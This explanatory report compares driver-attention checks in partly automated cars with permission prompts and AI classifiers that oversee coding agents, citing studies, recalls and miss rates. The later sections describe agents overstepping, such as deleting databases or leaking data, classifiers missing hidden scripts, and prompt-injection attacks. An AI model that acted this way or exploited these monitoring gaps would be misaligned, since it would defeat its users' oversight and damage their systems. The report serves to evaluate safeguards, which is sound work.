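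The answers were also predictions, made while watching a video rather than driving beside a trailer. Most owners believed that their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. Drivers can misremember even what they have just done. In Favaro's simulator, 78% of participants accelerated instead of braking after the automation switched off, and about a third of those later remembered braking. A better test of cooperative steering would randomly assign drivers to the same car with the feature on or off and record where they put their hands.

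## Attention checks and switched-off safety features in cars

Drivers take over badly if they haven't been watching the road, so most cars with Level 2 assistance check whether the driver is paying attention. No car can measure attention directly, so these cars detect signs that usually go with it, such as a hand on the wheel or a face turned towards the road.

### How the checks work

Many cars use a torque sensor, which detects the small twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. This sensor can miss a driver whose hand rests on the wheel without moving it, and it can register a driver as present while he is reading. Other cars use touch sensors or a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes. A camera measures attention more directly, because it can distinguish a driver looking ahead from one looking at her lap. But darkness or sunglasses can hide the eyes, and a driver can look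 straight at the road while thinking about something else.

If the driver fails the check, the car reminds her, mildly at first because a sudden alarm could startle her into swerving. Later warnings add sound or vibration because a driver who isn't looking at the display won't see an icon. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the assistance for a while. The early reminders are soft stops, and the lockout is a hard stop for drivers who ignore them.

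In the 2020 Tesla Model 3, the first reminder was silent and lasted up to about 15 seconds. Tones came next, and the car sometimes skipped stages before the slowdown and lockout.

### Fourteen drivers new to Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) found that new users learn to time their responses to these reminders. The researchers lent Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. For a month, cameras recorded each driver's face and hands, the car's display and the road ahead.

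The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Of these, 3,786 ended at the first reminder and 72 escalated, including 16 that ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, three drivers had the other four, and ten drivers had none.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first reminder, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
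| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of all warnings that escalated | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First reminders per 1,000 miles rose 26%, while escalations fell 64%. Over 99% of warnings in the last week were resolved at the first stage, so a manufacturer looking only at escalations would see a success.

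The video shows that drivers paid less attention by week four. The researchers coded what drivers did during each warning and for ten seconds before and after it. Around first reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Glances away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended.

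Escalations can fall because drivers pay attention and trigger fewer reminders, or because they answer each reminder sooner. First reminders became more common, so these drivers must have been answering sooner. To answer, they had to nudge the wheel or touch a control, and they could do either without looking at the road.

Drivers looked at the road less during a first reminder, because many looked at the central display where it appeared. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before the reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The reminder did change the behaviour that the sensor measured, at least for a few seconds. The share of time with no hands on the wheel fell from 48% before the reminder to 35% after it.

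Many of the reminders were also false alarms by Tesla's own standard. Where the driver's hands were visible, about half of the first reminders came when at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers also had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of eight of the nine lockouts the researchers could code. Drivers who are often told to do what they are already doing have some reason to treat the reminder as a nuisance to clear.

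Drivers' lapses seem to have become more frequent but shorter, which is partly an improvement because looking away for longer makes a crash more likely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout deter prolonged misuse. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on one driver who had fewer lockouts over time. Drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after five of the 16 lockouts, in two cases within two seconds.

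The study has other gaps. The researchers could not tell where drivers were looking for about a third of the first reminders. They coded only the moments around warnings, so they couldn't say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. No group drove without reminders, so we don't know how inattentive these drivers would have been without them.

### Distraction with and without automation

A second study, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), compared the same people driving with and without automation. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks. Volvo's Pilot Assist controls speed and steering and uses a torque sensor to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers on limited-access roads were eating, grooming, using a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

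Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering active with fewer interruptions. Group C drove after the second, which added a red icon and more urgent sounds to the reminders.

| Share of time distracted | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
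| Weeks 1–2, driving manually | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Weeks 1–2, with Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Weeks 3–4, driving manually | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Weeks 3–4, with Pilot Assist | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS announced that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B this was true only in the second half of the month. At first, those two groups were distracted less often with it on, perhaps because they didn't trust it yet.

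The figures for those groups also come from very little use of Pilot Assist. In the second half of the month, group A used it for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes, split among ten drivers, so one person's behavior on a single trip could change the result. Group C's figures deserve more weight because they come from almost 26 hours of use.

Group C had the most insistent reminders and was the most distracted, but the reminders may not be the reason. The researchers recruited people who drove more on highways for this group, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation. Drivers in every group also chose when to use Pilot Assist. If they turned it on in light traffic, when they would have felt freer to eat or pick up a phone anyway, the comparison with manual driving exaggerates Pilot Assist's effect on distraction.

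With Pilot Assist on, drivers in Group C had both hands off the wheel at most 2% of the time, yet they were distracted about a third of the time. They nearly always followed the rule that the car checked, but keeping one hand on the wheel left the other free to hold a phone.

*Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, a survey of owners, found that 53% of people using General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating it as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Some respondents had tried to get around the attention safeguards, but most found them helpful and felt safer with them.

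### The Tesla recall and the inquiry into it

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of these, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for most drivers to start responding, and in 19 of those 59 for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

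The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for attention but weren't paying attention when they needed to. That makes the crashes stronger evidence against the torque check than a driver nudging the wheel on an empty motorway. They don't show how often the check failed, because they exclude drivers who saw a hazard and avoided it.

NHTSA also found 111 crashes in which a Tesla driver seemed to have overridden the automated steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automated steering but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. The other makers' cars that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on the driver with a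 system that could operate in too many places.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all its cars on US roads, for a software update. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without noticing | An optional setting that makes cruise control switch off too |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls such as lights |
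| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers are repeatedly inattentive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The suspension is the only part that increases the driver's penalty for repeated inattention. The volunteer who had 12 lockouts in a month would probably have lost Autopilot for at least a week.

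NHTSA soon doubted that the remedy was adequate and opened an inquiry in April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes among updated cars. That count isn't enough to judge the remedy, because we would also need to know how far the updated cars had driven and how many crashes to expect without the update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, reports that agency testers covered the cabin camera and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that, while the car was moving, a driver could change the setting meant to prevent accidental overrides. In cars that received the update after sale, this setting was off by default, and owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on.

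By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts every car that received the software as remedied, even if the owner never turned on the optional setting.

Regulators have also dealt with products and settings that suppressed reminders to hold the wheel. In 2018 NHTSA told a company to stop selling a device that imitated a driver's hands on the wheel. In July 2023 the agency wrote to Tesla about an Autopilot configuration, provided by Tesla itself, that let people drive for long periods without a prompt to turn the wheel. Autobody News reported on the letter in *Tesla Receives Special Order from NHTSA Regarding Autopilot Probe*.

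### Phones and sleeping drivers in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals, but it is still a driver-assistance system and requires the driver's full attention. In December 2025 an owner posted that the newest version had not warned them when they looked at a phone, and asked whether they could text while driving. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* quotes Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as replying, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, as Rogelberg (2025) notes in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*.

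If a car's attention check allows more phone use, it will issue fewer warnings to drivers who behave as before. A manufacturer could then report a lower warning rate even though nobody had become more attentive. Warning counts from before and after such a change are not comparable unless someone also records where drivers are looking.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the US government to act on misuse of both Tesla systems. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when the cabin camera is obstructed, visibility is poor, or the driver is wearing sunglasses or a hat.

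The videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep, since people post the most striking clips and nobody knows how many trips went unfilmed. A short clip may also end before the car's warnings begin. But if the drivers were asleep, the monitoring had not kept them awake. A regulator could answer Krishnamoorthi's questions by testing.

NHTSA's larger investigations of Full Self-Driving are mostly about how the car drives. In October 2025 it opened one covering 2.9 million vehicles after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. Another, covering 3.2 million vehicles, concerns whether the system can detect problems and warn the driver in poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency moved this second investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that usually comes before any recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature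 After Software Updates* (2026).

Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the approval relied on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. Without the file, outsiders can't check what evidence Tesla gave that its monitoring works.

### Warnings that owners leave off

Drivers can permanently switch off many safety features, and they switch off some much more often than others. IIHS researchers have checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. In a 2016 study of Hondas, lane-departure warning was on in about a third of the cars, while forward collision warning was on in nearly all. In a later study of several brands, lane systems were on in about half the cars and front crash prevention was on in more than nine out of ten.

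The most likely reason for the gap is annoyance. A lane-departure warning can go off whenever a driver drifts over a line or changes lanes without signalling, which happens often and is usually harmless. A collision warning goes off less often, and the danger is more obvious when it does. These checks record the setting on one day, so they don't show when or why the owner switched the warning off.

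The type of signal seems to matter too. In a University of Michigan study of General Motors cars, lane-departure warnings were off about half the time, but drivers whose seats vibrated left the warnings on more than drivers who heard beeps. Unlike a beep, a vibrating seat bothers only the driver. Drivers were not randomly assigned a type of warning, though, so differences between the cars or their buyers may explain some of the gap.

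A warning's default setting can greatly affect how often it is on, even if the warning itself doesn't change. Suppose a driver dislikes a warning enough to switch it off on three trips in ten. If the car turns the warning back on at each start, it stays on for the other seven. If the car saves her choice, she may switch the warning off once and not think about it again, leaving it off on every later trip.

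In the European Union, intelligent speed assistance warns drivers who exceed the limit or makes it harder for them to do so. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start. This reset should keep the system on for more trips overall. It may do less on the trips that matter, because a driver in a hurry has the most reason to switch it off. In British trials of an overridable speed limiter, researchers at the University of Leeds found that drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was probably needed most. A fair test of the European reset would therefore measure how often the system is on when drivers would otherwise speed.

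Rules on automatic emergency braking are stricter, and they differ between Europe and the United States. European drivers can switch the system off for one trip through a sequence of actions. The US rule, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, prohibits a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, except in police vehicles. It allows a control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, to disable the system as a side effect.

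If, as the dealership figures suggest, more than 90% of owners already leave front crash prevention on, banning the switch can raise coverage by less than ten percentage points. Switching lane warnings back on at every start could raise their coverage by up to fifty points, but it would also annoy many more people, some of whom would switch the warning off again each time. Less irritating warnings might achieve more than either rule.

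### The brakes that Uber switched off in Tempe

When Uber's test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, Volvo's factory collision warning and emergency braking were off, as they always were while Uber's own system was driving. Avoiding a collision therefore depended on Uber's system and the test driver.

The NTSB's investigators reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

| Time before impact | What happened |
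|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Uber's system first detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It reclassified her several times, including as a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised an imminent collision and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | The test driver took control of the steering |

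Every time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Even after the delay, if full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system would only slow the car gradually and sound an alarm, leaving any emergency braking to the driver.

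Uber had also weakened that last safeguard. In the autumn before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the driver, but nobody was checking in real time whether she was watching the road. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the frequency of its radars, which had interfered with Volvo's, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on while Uber's system drove.

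## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

An AI coding agent writes and runs software on its user's computer. Like Uber's test driver, the user supervises a machine that is usually right, but many agents stop to ask permission before they act, and users nearly always grant it.

### What the agent asks and how users can answer

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent reads the code, which it can usually do without asking, then tries to edit a file, install a package, run the tests and upload the result. With manual approval, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes it, the company's agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and the user decides whether to allow them.

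Some answers to a permission prompt also apply to later actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Across products, users have four main choices.

| Choice | What it covers | Who checks the next similar action |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | The action on the screen | The user |
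| Approve a class of actions | Matching actions, for the session or longer | Nobody |
| Skip prompts | Almost every action in the session | Nobody |
| Let a classifier decide | Actions that no other rule already settles | A second AI model |

A user who approves a single action is passing a soft stop. Approving a class of actions disables the safeguard for later actions in that class, and skipping prompts disables it for all later actions. Even a user who thinks carefully before giving a standing permission sees only the current command, and the same permission may later cover a very different one.

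Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. If the command runs a script, approving it approves everything in the script, though the user may see only the script's name.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

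In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the company published in March, gave the figure as 93%. If the company counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly high approval rate, about 99%, for the AI model that reviews actions in OpenAI's Codex. An AI reviewer doesn't approve actions out of boredom, so a rate that high can simply mean that most actions are harmless.

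Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude Code's plans, which describe the changes it proposes, that users reject. Users therefore do read some of what the agent shows them. But a user who rejects a plan can say what to change and ask the agent to keep planning, so many rejections are probably ordinary revisions, as when a programmer prefers a different design. Accepting a plan can also give a standing permission, because one option starts the work with a classifier reviewing the actions instead of the user.

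Many users let coding agents act without asking each time. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run unprompted. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

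The 62% includes people who once silenced prompts for a harmless test as well as people who bypass them every day. The 25% is closer to a measure of coverage, but it counts sessions rather than dangerous actions. Users may bypass prompts mostly in long sessions with many actions, which would make coverage worse than it looks, or mostly on isolated machines, where a mistake does little damage. Actions that a user has permanently allowed no longer produce prompts, so the 97% doesn't include them.

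*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. If so, repeated approval is a poor basis for granting an agent standing permission.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that writing permission rules in advance gave less protection than answering a prompt for every action. Its 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The group that answered prompts blocked 59.6% of those seven, while the group that first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked only 39.6%.

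The rules themselves let few actions through. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Writing rules may have made people feel already protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researcher added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended.

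### How the classifier reviews an action

Claude Code's *auto mode* hands most of the approving to a second AI model, the classifier. As Anthropic described it in March, an action goes through these steps:

1. The software allows actions that only read information, edits to files inside the project, and anything the user's narrower rules permit. It sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
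2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the classifier still objects, it blocks the action and the agent looks for another way to do the task.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

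The second check reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could be from about 9% to 30%.

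In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat that as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed both so that neither the agent nor text planted on a web page could lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't. As a result, the classifier may not have the contents of a script that the agent is about to run.

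### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

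Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers or only the classifier caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

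Using both the testers and the classifier as checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were a weak backup because they refused just 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, a concern in hospitals, and the evidence is cleaner than most of the evidence from hospitals because every command counted was dangerous.

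But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly reaches the fiftieth sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

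As in other staged tests, the testers had nothing of their own to lose but knew someone was evaluating them, so the result could be biased in either direction. Programmers working on their own projects would also know more about them, such as which database holds the customers' orders.

The study also used only one kind of event, a clearly dangerous command. Agents can overstep in less obvious ways, such as deleting a folder that looks temporary but isn't. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in this study and 17% of the real cases from March. People did catch some of those real cases, which Anthropic found by looking for actions its employees had refused. Anthropic doesn't report how often the 1,053 testers refused harmless commands, so we can't compare their false alarms with the classifier's.

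Anthropic designed the study, paid for it and sells the product. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and its announcement says that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap is large enough that people would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often on their own projects as they did in the test to match the classifier.

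People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In the experiment with the simulated assistant, people who answered every prompt blocked nearly 60% of the out-of-scope actions. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third concerned something they hadn't asked for. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the out-of-scope actions were quite different from dangerous commands. But they suggest that the Anthropic study measured how people respond to frequent technical prompts that are nearly always harmless, rather than the best that human review can do.

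### Evidence from real sessions

To address doubts about the artificial setting, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. The model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

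Users chose their own mode, so the auto and manual sessions may have involved different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, the riskiest work ends up in the manual group, which makes manual approval look worse than it is.

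Counting only flagged sessions is another problem. Manual and auto mode could each have serious harm in 63 of 10,000 sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. To compare them, we would need the rate of harm per session, or better still per dangerous action, across all sessions.

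Vorwerck also reports that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. This figure alone doesn't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous, because at the false alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful. It might be, and the Gusto engineer thought the blocks he encountered were justified.

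### Outside tests and rival products

The classifier's miss rate varies greatly from test to test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the classifier on requests that made the user's goal clear but didn't specify how much the agent was allowed to do.

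| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, March | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after the improvements | 12%, then 7% |
| The clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Real cases of agents overstepping, March | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks to stress the system, so the 81% miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary work. Some of the misses occurred because the classifier never reviewed the action. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 37% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without review. Agents sometimes made such edits when the tool they would normally have used was missing. But the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it reviewed, and it blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Anthropic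 has changed the classifier since the April test.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission prompts bypassed and no classifier. The models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds.

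Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of this result. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack, reported by an outside researcher later in August, that worked in three of five runs.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the problem of hidden scripts with pairs of tasks that had the same request and command and differed only in whether the program that the command started was harmful. A reviewer who reads only the request and the command can't tell the two tasks apart. When Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Because they changed the classifier, this figure doesn't measure the product that Anthropic sells.

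Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a sealed-off environment and then gives an AI reviewer a summary of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper undoes the changes. With Caper in place of the classifier, harm fell to 6.9%, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless twins. In one task, the user asked for a routine database update that also deleted three tables. The reviewer blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

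Human reviewers might also do better if prompts showed effects instead of commands, though Wu and colleagues tested only AI reviewers. The method requires running the command without network access, because nothing can undo sending a password.

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a simpler partial remedy. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that Cursor's classifier can open a project's files before deciding whether to block an action. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include an interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

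OpenAI reports a figure close to Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Such a system also rarely involves the user. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within limits that the software enforced, and manual approval would have produced prompts for the other 720. The reviewer denied seven of those, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases. But OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own tests, so the similar scores don't show that the two reviewers are equally good.

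### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic examined this in a study of Claude Code use published in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

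Experienced users may have moved from checking everything in advance to intervening when needed. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, but the study can't show that their oversight is as good as it was when they checked everything. People interrupt for many reasons, such as changing their minds or finding the agent's approach dull, and the figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, which would leave a more trusting group among the experienced.

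*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), adds that Claude Code's default at the time was to request approval for each action. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from users who had always wanted fewer prompts and took a while to change the setting.

Interrupting an agent also protects less than approving its actions when the agent acts quickly or runs unattended. An agent can delete a database faster than anyone can react, whereas a prompt holds the action until the user answers. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, who runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

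He still keeps some oversight. He received three proposed code changes in the morning, and engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands in advance. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he goes back to approving each comment before it goes out. Review afterwards works well for code, because a programmer can reject a bad change before it reaches customers, but it comes too late for a leaked password or a deleted database with no backup.

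### The default since August 2026

Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In late October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on several plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Automated runs, and organisations with a special setup for US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

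The new default is probably a stronger safeguard than the old one for people who approved every prompt by reflex, but it may be weaker for those who read every command carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for the latter, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The change helps least the users who have the weakest protection. People who had set Claude Code to bypass prompts by default kept that setting, although some of them were offered a one-time chance to switch. A quarter of sessions had been starting with prompts bypassed, so it matters how many of those users accepted, but Anthropic hasn't said.

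Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve one category of action, even with the user's consent: sending code, secrets or other private data to an outside destination that the user hasn't marked as trusted. The user can lift other blocks, such as those on deleting cloud storage or releasing software to customers, by naming the exact action, but a vague request to tidy up isn't enough.

Even a "never" rule works only if the classifier recognises the action, and in March it missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. The rule also applies only to the agent. A user can leave auto mode or run the command personally, and Anthropic lets operators replace the built-in list of forbidden actions with their own.

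OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a Codex user who disagrees with the reviewer's denial of an action can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks it again, taking the user's approval into account. This is an override in the strict sense, because the safeguard stays in place for the next action. Companies that use Claude Code can add stricter rules than Anthropic's defaults. These rules block an action before the classifier reviews it, and employees can't override them.

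## Filters and usage limits that deploying organisations can change

Most people use an AI model through a product that an organisation has built on it, such as a bank's chatbot or a hospital's transcription tool. This organisation is an operator too, and it can often change safeguards that its users never see.

### Four places to put a safeguard

Suppose a games studio uses a model to write a scene in which a villain plans a poisoning. The model may refuse because of its training. A separate filter may block the studio's request or the model's answer. The provider may also reserve its least restricted model for customers who apply for it, and the contract may forbid some uses even if nothing in the software prevents them.

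| Safeguard | Who can change it | Does the customer need permission? | Can the provider see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The developer, by training a new model | Customers can steer the model with instructions but can't retrain it at will | Yes |
| Input and output filters | The customer, within the provider's limits | For some settings, at some providers | Usually, because the filter runs on its servers |
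| Account-level access | The provider | Yes, by application | Yes |
| Contract terms | Both parties, by agreement | Yes | It sees a change in the terms, but perhaps not a breach of them |

The table assumes that the model runs on the provider's servers. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. A customer who switches a filter off therefore still gets a model trained to refuse some requests, and may notice no difference if the model already refuses what the filter would have blocked.

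### Defaults at three providers

Developers who use Google's models through the Gemini API can adjust its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. In October 2026, these filters were off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Developers can turn each one on and choose how readily it blocks content. They can't change the protection against what Google calls core harms, such as content that endangers children. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that its fixed protections cover.

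Google's defaults used to be stricter. In March 2025, *Understand and use safety settings*, a Google guide for app developers, described a default of blocking content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By November 2025, Google blocked nothing by default on its newer stable models in the Gemini API. The March and November documents cover different products, so they don't establish a single date for the change. Google Cloud's page of June 2026 lists "off" as the default in one place and the old default in another.

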